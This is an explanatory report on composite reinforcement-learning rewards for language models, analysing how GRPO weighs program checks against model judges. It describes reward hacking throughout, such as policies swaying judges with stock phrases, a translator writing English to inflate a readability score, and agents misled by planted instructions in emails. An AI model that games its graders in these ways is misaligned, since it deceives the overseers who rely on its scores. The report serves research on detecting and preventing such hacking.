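# How optimization shifts to the weakest judge-evaluated term in a composite reward

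## Rewards that combine program checks with judge verdicts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs. The model being trained, called the *policy*, generates outputs for a prompt. A *reward function* assigns each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The updated model then generates the next outputs to be scored. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that errors in the scoring can therefore carry over into later learning.

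One check can supply the whole reward for a math problem with a known answer, but most tasks have more than one thing to score. A coding assistant should write code that runs and also explain it, and a search agent should find the right answer without taking too long. Designers therefore score several things separately and combine the scores by a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum. The result is a *composite reward*, and each scored part is a term.

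### What a program can check and what it cannot

A *hard-checked term* comes from a deterministic program, such as a test suite, a compiler, a length check, or a check for an exact match with a reference answer. A *judged term* comes from a trained model called the *judge*, usually a language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. Many papers call the judge a verifier. Many terms of both kinds are *predicates*, yes-or-no tests that enter the reward as 1 or 0. A *learned predicate* is one that a judge decides. Judges can also return graded scores, such as 0.7.

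Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, between "programmatic verifiers" and "learned evaluators". For programs, they worry about whether the code runs reliably, whether it covers what the designer meant, and whether the policy can tamper with it. Their concerns about judges are calibration, uncertainty and robustness.

Designers accept the problems that come with a judge because programs cannot check every criterion. A program can count the words in an explanation and confirm that it contains a citation with a working link, but it cannot tell whether a newcomer would follow the explanation or whether the cited page supports it. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a guide to a software library for building training environments, recommends a judge for criteria too subjective for a handwritten rule, such as "is this explanation clear?"

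One older way around the problem was to measure how many words an output shares with a reference answer. But a good answer can share few words with the reference, and Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that such measures tend to track human preferences poorly. Another was to train a reward model on human comparisons, which takes a large volume of data and can lead the model to favor length or formatting. Adapting a judge with written criteria to a new task takes only a new prompt. But Wolfe notes that judges may also favor longer answers, as well as answers they wrote themselves, and that they struggle to grade answers to questions they could not solve.

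### The rubric

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training reward for medical and science questions. With k criteria, weights w₁ to w_k, and marks c₁ to c_k that are each 1 or 0, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

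Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9, for avoiding a common error). In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets all but the Important criterion scores 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. If the judge wrongly marks that criterion as met, the same answer scores 1.0.

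A single program check is the special case of this formula with one criterion of weight 1, so a rubric can mix program checks with judge verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. That variant did somewhat better in their tests, but it leaves no separate marks for each criterion to inspect.

### Three rules for combining terms

Write r₁ to rₙ for the scores of the n terms. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum:

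R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

OpenEnv's example gives 0.7 of the weight to the share of tests that a program passes and 0.3 to style.

A conjunction pays only as far as every term is satisfied. Designers write it as a minimum or a product:

R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)  or  R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

When every term is 0 or 1, the minimum and the product give the same reward, which is 1 if all terms pass and 0 otherwise. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou's GameMind Lab, 2026) uses the minimum of three terms, all program checks, for a role-playing chatbot. The reply must follow the markup rules, its spoken part must be 1 to 100 characters long, and no sentence may overlap too heavily with the character's earlier lines. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a model to judge whether content complies with a written policy, and its reward multiplies the term for a correct verdict by a judge's score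 for the quality of the reasoning.

A *gate* pays one term only if another has passed. With a threshold t:

R = r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

One of OpenEnv's examples gives no credit for tests or style until the code compiles. If r₁ can only be 0 or 1, a gate and a product give the same reward.

The rules can give the same output quite different scores. Suppose one term comes from a test suite and the other from a judge's score for clarity.

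| Output | Average | Minimum | Product | Gate on tests, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tests pass, clarity 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No test passes, clarity 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these rules for combining test results with a judge's score, only averaging rewards a clear explanation of code that fails every test. However, we can't tell from the arithmetic for single outputs how each rule behaves over a whole training run.

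Commercial training services offer these rules ready-made. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation describes a "multigrader", which combines the scores of several graders using a formula the customer writes. The graders can be string checks, which return 0 or 1, the customer's own Python code, or a language model with a grading prompt. The formula can use addition, multiplication, minimum and maximum. A customer who wants a correct label and a clear explanation could average the scores from a string check and a model grader, or multiply them so that a wrong label earns zero. OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes nearly the same design, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve version, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

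### How training uses the total

Gunjal and colleagues, Kuaishou and *AdaGuard* all train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt the policy generates a group of outputs, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. Output i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Most versions also limit how far a single update can move the policy.

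In one example group of four, the reward is the plain average of a test score and a clarity score. The mean reward is 0.7, and the standard deviation is about 0.14.

| Output | Tests (program) | Clarity (judge) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

Output 2 has better code, while the judge scored output 3's explanation higher. Their advantages are identical because only the total rewards enter the formula. If the judge was wrong about output 3, nothing in the update reveals the error. *AdaGuard* uses a variant that standardizes each term within the group before combining them, but it still doesn't correct for errors in the judge's score.

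### Two mixed rewards in use

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with nine terms to train a small model that helps when an AI agent has strayed from its task, for instance because an email it read contained a planted instruction. The small model goes back through the agent's steps, works out where things went wrong, and decides whether to roll the agent back or call a human. It has to write its reasoning in one tagged block and its answer in another, with the answer formatted as JSON, a structured data format.

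Eight of the nine terms are program checks on form:

- three check the tags around the two blocks;
- two reward brevity, one for the reasoning and one for the whole output;
- three check that the JSON is valid, has the right keys, and holds permitted values.

El Hamraoui and colleagues added the ninth term because an output could pass all eight checks with generic filler in the text fields. For this term, a larger model that stays fixed during training reads the prompt, a short rubric for the role, and the output. It returns 1.0 for concrete, grounded and correct content, 0.5 for generic but not wrong content, and 0.0 for empty, invented or contradictory content, and it can return values in between. It is instructed to ignore formatting. The total reward is a weighted sum in which the judge's score has weight 1.0. GRPO runs on groups of four outputs.

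Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, mixed the two kinds of check inside a single term. SearchArt is an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web, and its reward is

R = R_outcome + λ₁R_format + λ₂R_turn

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The last two terms are program checks. R_format is 1 if every tool call in the run is valid and 0 if any is not. R_turn depends on how much of its allowance of turns the agent used: it pays in full across a middle range, tapers off on either side, and goes negative for runs that stop very early or drag on very late.

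R_outcome scores the final answer. A program first compares the answer with the reference, using exact match, numerical consistency or a similar rule. If they match, the term is 1. If the comparison is inconclusive, as with a paraphrase, an alternative name or an answer in another language, a judge compares the two and returns a score between 0 and 1. Whether the program or the judge sets the score therefore depends partly on how the policy phrases its answer. Under the published formula, the program can pass an answer or refer it to the judge, but it cannot fail one.

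### Which term rose, and was the rise earned?

Training nearly always raises a composite reward, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which term rose or whether the outputs improved in the way that term is meant to measure. The nine-term reward is a good first case because El Hamraoui and colleagues published scores for each term.

On 100 prompts kept out of training, the mean reward of one of their models, Granite 3.3 2B, rose from 3.68 to 5.15. The judge's score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. At weight 1.0, that accounts for 0.19 of the 1.47 gain, so most of the improvement came from the program checks. However, the program check for keeping the whole output short fell from 0.14 to 0.08. El Hamraoui and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge, which rewards richer reasoning and so encourages longer reasoning.

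The 0.19 is harder to interpret because the judge that supplied the training reward also graded the held-out prompts. The higher score could reflect better-grounded reasoning or a style that this judge overrates, a risk that El Hamraoui and colleagues raise. The training did produce a more useful model. In a test on 40 tasks with a planted instruction, agents reached 27.5% of their goals with the trained model's help and none with the untrained model's, compared with 35.3% when there was no planted instruction. But a recovery model that gets the output format wrong fails however well it reasons, so better formatting alone might explain much of that gain.

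*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains reward without gaining the quality that the reward is meant to measure. It can happen with program checks as well as judges. For judges, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. Detecting this requires other judges to score the same outputs. The *training score* is the training judge's reward, which the policy is optimized on; papers often call it the proxy reward. The *reference score* is the score that stronger judges not used in training give the same outputs.

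Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took their reference score from a panel of three leading models made by different companies. They used the same prompts, outputs, rubrics and weights for both scores, so any gap between the scores comes from the judges. They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which leaves room for error.

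Microsoft suggests an easier check, which is to watch for the reward on training prompts diverging from that on validation prompts. This can detect a policy that has overfitted its training prompts, but it would miss one that fools the judge equally well on both sets, since the same judge scores both. OpenAI advises comparing the model grader's scores with those of human experts, which does add a second opinion.

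A rubric allows the training judge to be compared with the reference judges on each criterion. A *false credit* is a criterion that the training judge marks as met and the reference judges reject. Mahmoud and colleagues count one only when all three reference judges reject the criterion, so their counts are on the low side. Every judge makes mistakes, so some false credit will appear even before training begins. To separate those mistakes from the effects of training, Mahmoud and colleagues take the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and measure what share the reference judges reject.

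## The view that training shifts effort to the judge-evaluated term

One view of composite rewards is that training shifts effort toward whichever judge-evaluated term is easiest to inflate, while the hard-checked terms stay roughly constant. "Effort" is shorthand for how much of each parameter update goes toward raising a particular term.

The view starts from a common belief that some kinds of reward are easier to hack than others. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes trained reward models as the most susceptible to hacking, warns that policies can exploit language-model judges through verbosity or sycophancy, and treats rule-based checks as the default for mathematical reasoning. These claims consider each kind of reward separately, so they don't establish that training shifts effort between terms when a designer adds them together.

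### The cheapest next gain

A coding assistant's reward might give 0.8 of the weight to the share of tests passed and 0.2 to a judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether the explanation is clear. Going by the weights, tests matter four times as much as clarity.

Suppose that a stock phrase, such as "here is a simple step-by-step explanation", flips the judge's verdict from no to yes in 30% of outputs. Adding the phrase to every output raises the mean reward by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. Raising the test pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the assistant would have to raise its pass rate by 7.5 points to gain as much as it gets from the phrase.

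So a term's influence on training depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term changes for a given change in the policy. The designer chooses the weight but has little control over the second factor. The phrase is a few words long and identical on every prompt, whereas raising the pass rate by another 7.5 points might require fixing hundreds of unrelated bugs.

GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy has already sampled. The policy doesn't compare how hard each reward term is to raise, and a phrase that would fool the judge every time has no effect on training if the policy never writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems with a judge as the only reward. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The product usually predicted which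 flaw the policy would exploit first, and did so better than either rate alone. However, they had to plant the bad answers in the model's fine-tuning data, because the original model almost never produced them.

The term that is easiest to raise need not be scored by a judge. In the nine-term reward of El Hamraoui and colleagues, most of the gain came from program checks. Verma (2026) describes a worse case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five program-computed terms: correctness, use of the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma argues that re-tuning the weights only moves the problem, because each term still contributes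 to the reward whether or not the answer is right.

The marginal-gain argument explains why effort goes to a term that is easy to increase, but it needs two further steps to explain why that term would usually be the judge-evaluated one.

### What happens when every output passes

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which compares outputs within a group so that training doesn't need a separate model to estimate a baseline. As a result, a reward term has no influence on the update when it gives every output in the group the same score.

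Suppose every output in a group passes all the hard checks, or every output fails them all. The hard-checked terms then add the same amount, c, to each reward. If the judged term has weight w and the judge gives output i the score jᵢ, the reward is

Rᵢ = c + w jᵢ

Write j̄ for the judge's mean score in the group and s for the standard deviation of its scores. The mean reward is c + w j̄, so each output differs from the mean by w(jᵢ − j̄). Adding c to every reward doesn't change their spread, and multiplying the judge's scores by w multiplies the spread by w, so the standard deviation of the rewards is ws. The advantage is

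Aᵢ = w(jᵢ − j̄) / (ws) = (jᵢ − j̄) / s

Both c and w have disappeared. In such a group the judge alone determines the update, and lowering its weight changes nothing.

Take eight outputs from the coding assistant that all pass every test. The judge accepts three of the explanations as clear and rejects five.

| Case | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
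|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass, w = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.097 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| All pass, w = 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.0097 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| All fail, w = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.097 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If the judge wrongly accepted two of the three explanations, two of the three outputs that GRPO reinforces are errors. The five rejected outputs all become less likely, even though their code is just as good. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that the other terms in a composite reward can give a correct output a negative advantage.

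The resulting update is also large. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks. That deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly. Since c and w cancel, the same result applies here to the judge's marks. Three acceptances out of eight give a deviation of 0.48, so the update from this group is nearly as large as any group can produce.

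Without a judged term, the model learns nothing from a group whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. Bay and Yearick estimate from published solve rates for 215,608 math problems that 44% of groups of eight would be like this. Researchers have looked for ways to use the computation otherwise wasted on these groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out the effect of padding an all-correct group with artificial outputs that score zero. Adding a judged term also gives these groups a training signal, but that signal comes entirely from the judge's scores.

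The judge's share of the training also grows as the policy gets better at the hard checks. If each output passes independently with probability p, all eight outputs in a group pass with probability p⁸. This happens in 17% of groups when the pass rate is 80%, 66% when it is 95%, and 92% when it is 99%.

### When the weights still matter

The cancellation holds only while the hard-checked part of the reward is the same for every output in the group. Suppose one of the eight outputs fails every test and the judge also rejects its explanation. With the original weights, the three accepted outputs get +0.73, the four that pass the tests but are rejected by the judge get +0.08, and the one that fails both gets −2.52. The judge's verdict now makes a difference of 0.65 between two outputs with passing code, down from 2.07 when all eight passed the tests. Cutting w to 0.02 reduces the difference to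 0.07.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general rule. When a designer adds the terms first and normalizes the total afterwards, the effective weight of term k is

effective weight = wₖ × (standard deviation of term k) / (standard deviation of the total reward)

A hard-checked term that gives every output the same score has an effective weight of zero, whatever its nominal weight. If only the judged term varies, its effective weight is 1. This seldom happens when the reward includes length penalties or other graded checks, because they rarely give eight outputs identical scores.

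A judge that returns graded scores can distort training even when its scores barely differ. If it gives seven outputs 0.80 and the eighth 0.81, and the hard checks are constant, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same amplification in language models that recommend items, where the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If one output in a group names an item that only one of 40 people chose, it can get the same advantage as an output that names an item all 40 chose. The paper calls this a worst case. One model's training did diverge under this scaling, but another trained normally with a control on length.

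Several details of the training method also affect the result:

- Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. The cancellation is then very close but not exact, and it fails if w is so small that ws is comparable to the constant.
- Many runs penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, using a measure called *KL divergence*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard GRPO puts this penalty in the training loss, outside the advantage, so w still cancels. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, it varies between outputs and w matters again.
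- Dr. GRPO, a variant that Bay and Yearick analyze, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantage is then w(jᵢ − j̄), so a tenth of the weight gives a tenth of the advantage. Girgis and colleagues instead normalize each term separately before applying the weights, which also keeps w in the result.

The claim that lowering the judge's weight is useless is true of standard GRPO in unanimous groups. In other cases it is at best partly true, and sometimes false.

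### Mistakes that the policy can repeat

Letting the judge's verdicts decide the outcome within a group does no harm if those verdicts are right, so the last step in the argument concerns the kinds of mistakes judges make.

A check is *sound* if it passes only outputs that have the property it tests for. An exact match against a known whole-number answer is close to sound. The policy can raise its score on that check only by getting more answers right, and each new problem needs its own solution.

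A judge responds to patterns in text, so a wording that sways it on one prompt may sway it on many others. Some of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a bare opening like "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a math problem. Once a policy has learned such a wording, it can use it on any prompt. Thousands of prompts then push the parameters in the same direction, while fixes to individual bugs push them in different directions.

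Difficult prompts make the problem worse. When the judge accepts few of the other outputs in a group, an error it accepts scores far above the group's mean. Lyu and colleagues calculated that such an error got about 2.6 times the advantage on difficult prompts that it got on easy ones, and the policy exploited the judge only on difficult prompts. Their reward had no hard-checked terms, but a composite reward behaves the same way within a group whose hard-checked terms are constant, so the result should carry over to those groups.

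*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies easily exploited grade-school math judges that had no special training for the task, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions rather than odd phrases. A policy can't paste in a wrong solution as it can a phrase, so "at will" is too strong for this case. It has to produce more of the kinds of wrong solution that the judge tends to miss, which is possible only if the judge's misses follow a pattern.

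The contrast between judges and programs also assumes that the programs are sound, and many are not. A test suite with gaps will pass code written only to satisfy its tests, and a policy can satisfy a length reward by padding.

### What economics predicts

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts, where a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Two of the main results seem to conflict.

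Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who chooses an amount of effort tᵢ for each task i. The employer sees only a signal, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise that averages zero, and pays a rate αᵢ per unit of signal on top of a fixed wage. The worker puts effort into each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. If the tasks don't affect one another and the noise in each signal is independent, the best rate for the employer is

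αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, r is the worker's aversion to risk, Cᵢᵢ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. The best rate is lower when the signal is noisier, because workers who dislike risk need compensation for pay that depends on luck. The worker then puts less effort into the task.

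If a worker's tasks compete for the same effort, paying for one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' standardized test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. In some cases the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, even if one task is easy to measure.

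Applied directly to a composite reward, this predicts the opposite of the view. Effort should shift away from the judged term, because clarity is measured poorly while passing the tests is measured well.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) considers a different flaw, a measure that doesn't match what the employer cares about. Baker shows that contracts based on such a measure generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the worker isn't averse to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom summarize the problem as imperfect proxies leading the worker to misallocate effort. On this account, workers put effort into what raises the measure, even when it doesn't serve the employer's goal.

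The two predictions are compatible if the judge's errors are divided into those the policy can influence and those it can't. Errors it can't influence push effort away from the judged term. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation for this doesn't fully apply, because a policy trained to maximize average reward isn't averse to risk, and designers don't necessarily lower the weight of a noisy term. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) uses a version of the model without risk aversion, in which the worker responds only to expected pay, so noise that averages to zero doesn't affect the worker's choices.

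Random mistakes in a yes-or-no verdict do change the expected reward, however. Suppose the clarity judge is wrong 20% of the time, regardless of the output. It then accepts 80% of clear explanations and 20% of unclear ones. Writing clearly raises the expected reward by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, which is 40% less than the 0.2 it would add under a perfect judge.

Training directs effort toward judge errors that the policy can influence. Suppose the stock phrase raises the acceptance rate for unclear explanations from 20% to 50%. That adds 0.06 to the reward, half as much as learning to write clearly, and takes only a few words. If the phrase raises the rate for clear explanations only from 80% to 85%, it also reduces the reward for learning to write clearly. A policy that already uses the phrase gains just 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.07 from writing clearly, compared with 0.12 without the phrase.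 Training can therefore shift effort on a judged term from writing clearly to exploiting the judge's errors, and the term's training score can rise throughout.

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for manipulation too, such as falsifying accounts. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to statewide tests to get a better performance rating. Standardized tests are about as close as teaching gets to a hard-checked term, so subjective judgments aren't the only measures that can be manipulated.

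*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this line of economics to AI training. Wang and Huang see an advantage over most human contracts, because a designer can often inspect a reward model to find out what it responds to.

### Earlier evidence from learned reward models

Before rubrics and language-model judges became common training rewards, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a learned score for too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting human ratings throughout training was too expensive. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons between outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results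 with the gold model. In this report's terms, the smaller models gave the training score and the gold model gave the reference score.

The training score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With natural logarithms, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold score turned down. More training data for the reward model also helped. A larger policy didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one, and a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

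*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of data is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what plain noise would do. Suppose the training score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. When X and Z follow normal distributions, the share of any gain in the score that reflects real quality is, on average,

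Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as quality does, half the gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. Under this model, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Since the gold score fell in the experiments, something other than this kind of noise contributed. That fits the distinction between the two kinds of error, because training a policy toward outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly can make its outputs worse while its score improves.

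These experiments support the claim that policies exploit learned rewards. They can't show a shift between terms, because a single reward model supplied the whole reward. The models were also small by current standards, and larger reward models held up better, so the numbers may not apply to the judges in use today.

### What has to be true for the shift to happen

The view makes a conditional prediction about a training run. It goes through only if all of these conditions hold:

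- The hard-checked terms are constant within many groups, or raising them further takes much more change to the policy than swaying the judge does. A run that starts with a pass rate of 50% has plenty of honest reward left to collect.
- The judge's scores still vary within those groups. A criterion that every output meets, or that none does, drops out of the advantage just as a constant test score does.
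- Some of the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, and the policy already produces that pattern occasionally. A judge with many flaws is safe for as long as the policy samples none of them.
- Following the pattern is easier than meeting the criterion. If writing clearly is as easy as sounding clear, the training score and the reference score should rise together.
- The hard checks are sound enough that the policy can't cheat them more cheaply than it can the judge.

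A designer can test most of these conditions before training by sampling a few hundred groups from the starting policy and measuring how often the hard checks are unanimous, how much the judge's scores vary within those unanimous groups, and, using a stronger judge, how often the training judge gives false credit. But these samples won't show what the policy will produce later in training, and the first condition tends to become true as training succeeds.

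Even when all five hold, scores on the hard-checked terms needn't fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for tasks that help each other, so that paying for one makes the other easier. For example, an assistant that learns to explain its code carefully may notice more of its own bugs. And if pursuing the judge's approval does start to break the code, some groups will contain both passing and failing outputs. The test results affect the advantages again in those groups, as in the earlier example, where the one failing output got an advantage of −2.52.

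When every output in a group passes the tests, the view predicts that test scores will stay level, the judged score will rise, and a reference score for the same criterion will lag behind it. But when every output fails, failing doesn't lower any output's reward relative to the others, so the update reinforces whichever explanations of broken code the judge scores highest.

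## The view that the easiest term wins, learned or not

A rival view holds that training raises whichever term varies most among the sampled outputs and needs the least change in the policy to improve, whether a program or a trained model computes it. That term may be a judge's score, but it may also be a length limit, a formula or a test suite, and the term that gets worse may be the learned one.

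The view depends on two separate properties of a term. Its *spread* within a group determines how much of each update it controls, and its *ease* determines how far it rises as the updates add up.

### How spread determines a term's influence

Some terms track the GRPO advantage much more closely than others, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove what this depends on. Write σᵢ for the standard deviation of term i within a group, σ for that of the total reward, and Xᵢ for the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. In a very large group,

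correlation of term i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

If the terms are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ / σ, which matches the effective weight that Girgis and colleagues derived. For example, two uncorrelated terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. If a term tends to fall when a term with more spread rises, its correlation with the advantage can be negative. GRPO then pushes the term down instead of just neglecting it.

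The formula doesn't depend on what computes each term, and a term can dominate just because its numbers are bigger. Hu, Jing and colleagues' *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a worked example in which one of three terms supplies about 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to scale its advantages.

A reward term's spread doesn't always reflect how easy the term is to improve. Ichihara and colleagues ran a simulation in which a policy chose among 50 options, each with a fixed value, and received three readings of that value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two steadier readings slowly or not at all because the noisiest one dominated the updates, even though the policy could not influence the noise. A judge that makes large random errors could crowd out the other terms in the same way, even if the policy never fools it.

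### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. Their reward added a readability score to the score from BLEURT, a trained neural model that compares a translation with a reference. In the run whose training curves they published, readability always had the larger standard deviation.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing English instead of Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it returned a simpler English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, the measure of translation quality. A version trained with each term normalized separately wrote Japanese that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The English sentence therefore scored 0.59 higher on readability and only 0.12 lower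 on translation quality.

The readability score comes from a fixed formula. PyPI's *jReadability* page, which documents the software package that Ichihara and colleagues used, gives it as

readability = 11.724 − 0.056 × (words per sentence) − 0.126 × (% words of Chinese origin) − 0.042 × (% native Japanese words) − 0.145 × (% verbs) − 0.044 × (% particles)

An English sentence avoids most of these deductions. If the package finds no Japanese words, verbs or particles in the model's 14-word sentence, the formula gives about 10.9, though the package's scale for Japanese text is only 0.5 to 6.5. Ichihara and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1, so they must have rescaled the formula's output. The model exploited the programmed term and neglected the learned one.

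However, the formula came from data. *Development of a text readability assessment system to support reading activities*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, records that the formula's developers fitted its coefficients to texts of known difficulty, mostly from Japanese textbooks. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in difficulty. It is in effect a tiny learned model with fixed coefficients, and it failed as learned judges often do, on text unlike the text it was fitted to. BLEURT wasn't much of a safeguard either, since it gave 0.57 to a sentence that wasn't a translation.

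Ichihara and colleagues ran similar experiments on two other tasks, with different combinations of formulas and learned models. The table gives the average scores for the Llama model before and after GRPO training.

| Task | Term that rose | Change | Term that fell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | Readability (formula) | 0.67 to 0.90 | Translation quality (learned) | 0.65 to 0.60 |
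| English to Chinese | Readability (learned) | 2.44 to 2.98 | Translation quality (learned) | 0.69 to 0.62 |
| Following instructions | Response quality (learned) | 5.26 to 5.56 | Closeness to a reference length (formula) | 0.42 to 0.37 |

The Chinese run is the most informative comparison because it replaced the readability formula with a trained model, and the policy learned the same exploit. The share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. The instruction-following run fits both the view that judged terms win and the view that the easiest term wins. The learned reward model's scores reach several points while the length term can't exceed 1, so the reward model's scores probably varied more. The reward model also tends to favor long answers, which conflicts with the length term.

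The trade-off didn't appear in every model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Japanese readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss on BLEURT. Even where BLEURT fell, the translations didn't always get worse overall. Ichihara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, compare translations from before and after GRPO. It chose the post-GRPO translations 35.6% of the time for Llama and 66% of the time for Sarashina, a Japanese model.

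In a further experiment, Ichihara and colleagues gave a heavy readability penalty to any output that a language detector identified as not Chinese. This reduced the share of such outputs after GRPO training to 1.2%. Readability still varied more than BLEURT, and GRPO still concentrated on it, but BLEURT now rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 71.5% of the time. The difference in variation explains why GRPO concentrated on readability in both Chinese runs, but the damage in the earlier run came from the model being able to score well on readability without writing Chinese.

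### A length limit that fills up first

Differences in scale can't explain every case. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA on competition math problems with two rewards computed by programs. One gave 1 for a correct answer and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so neither term can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

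The length term was much easier to raise, because a policy can satisfy it on every problem by stopping sooner. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reached nearly the full length score within about 100 of its 500 training steps. Its correctness score dipped during the same period and then recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

Correctness did not recover equally on all problems. On AIME, a hard competition exam, GRPO training cut the share of over-long responses from 91.5% to 10.8%, but accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1%. Accuracy rose on three of the other four benchmarks. Training traded some accuracy on the hardest problems for responses that really were shorter, as the designers had asked, so the model wasn't exploiting a loophole.

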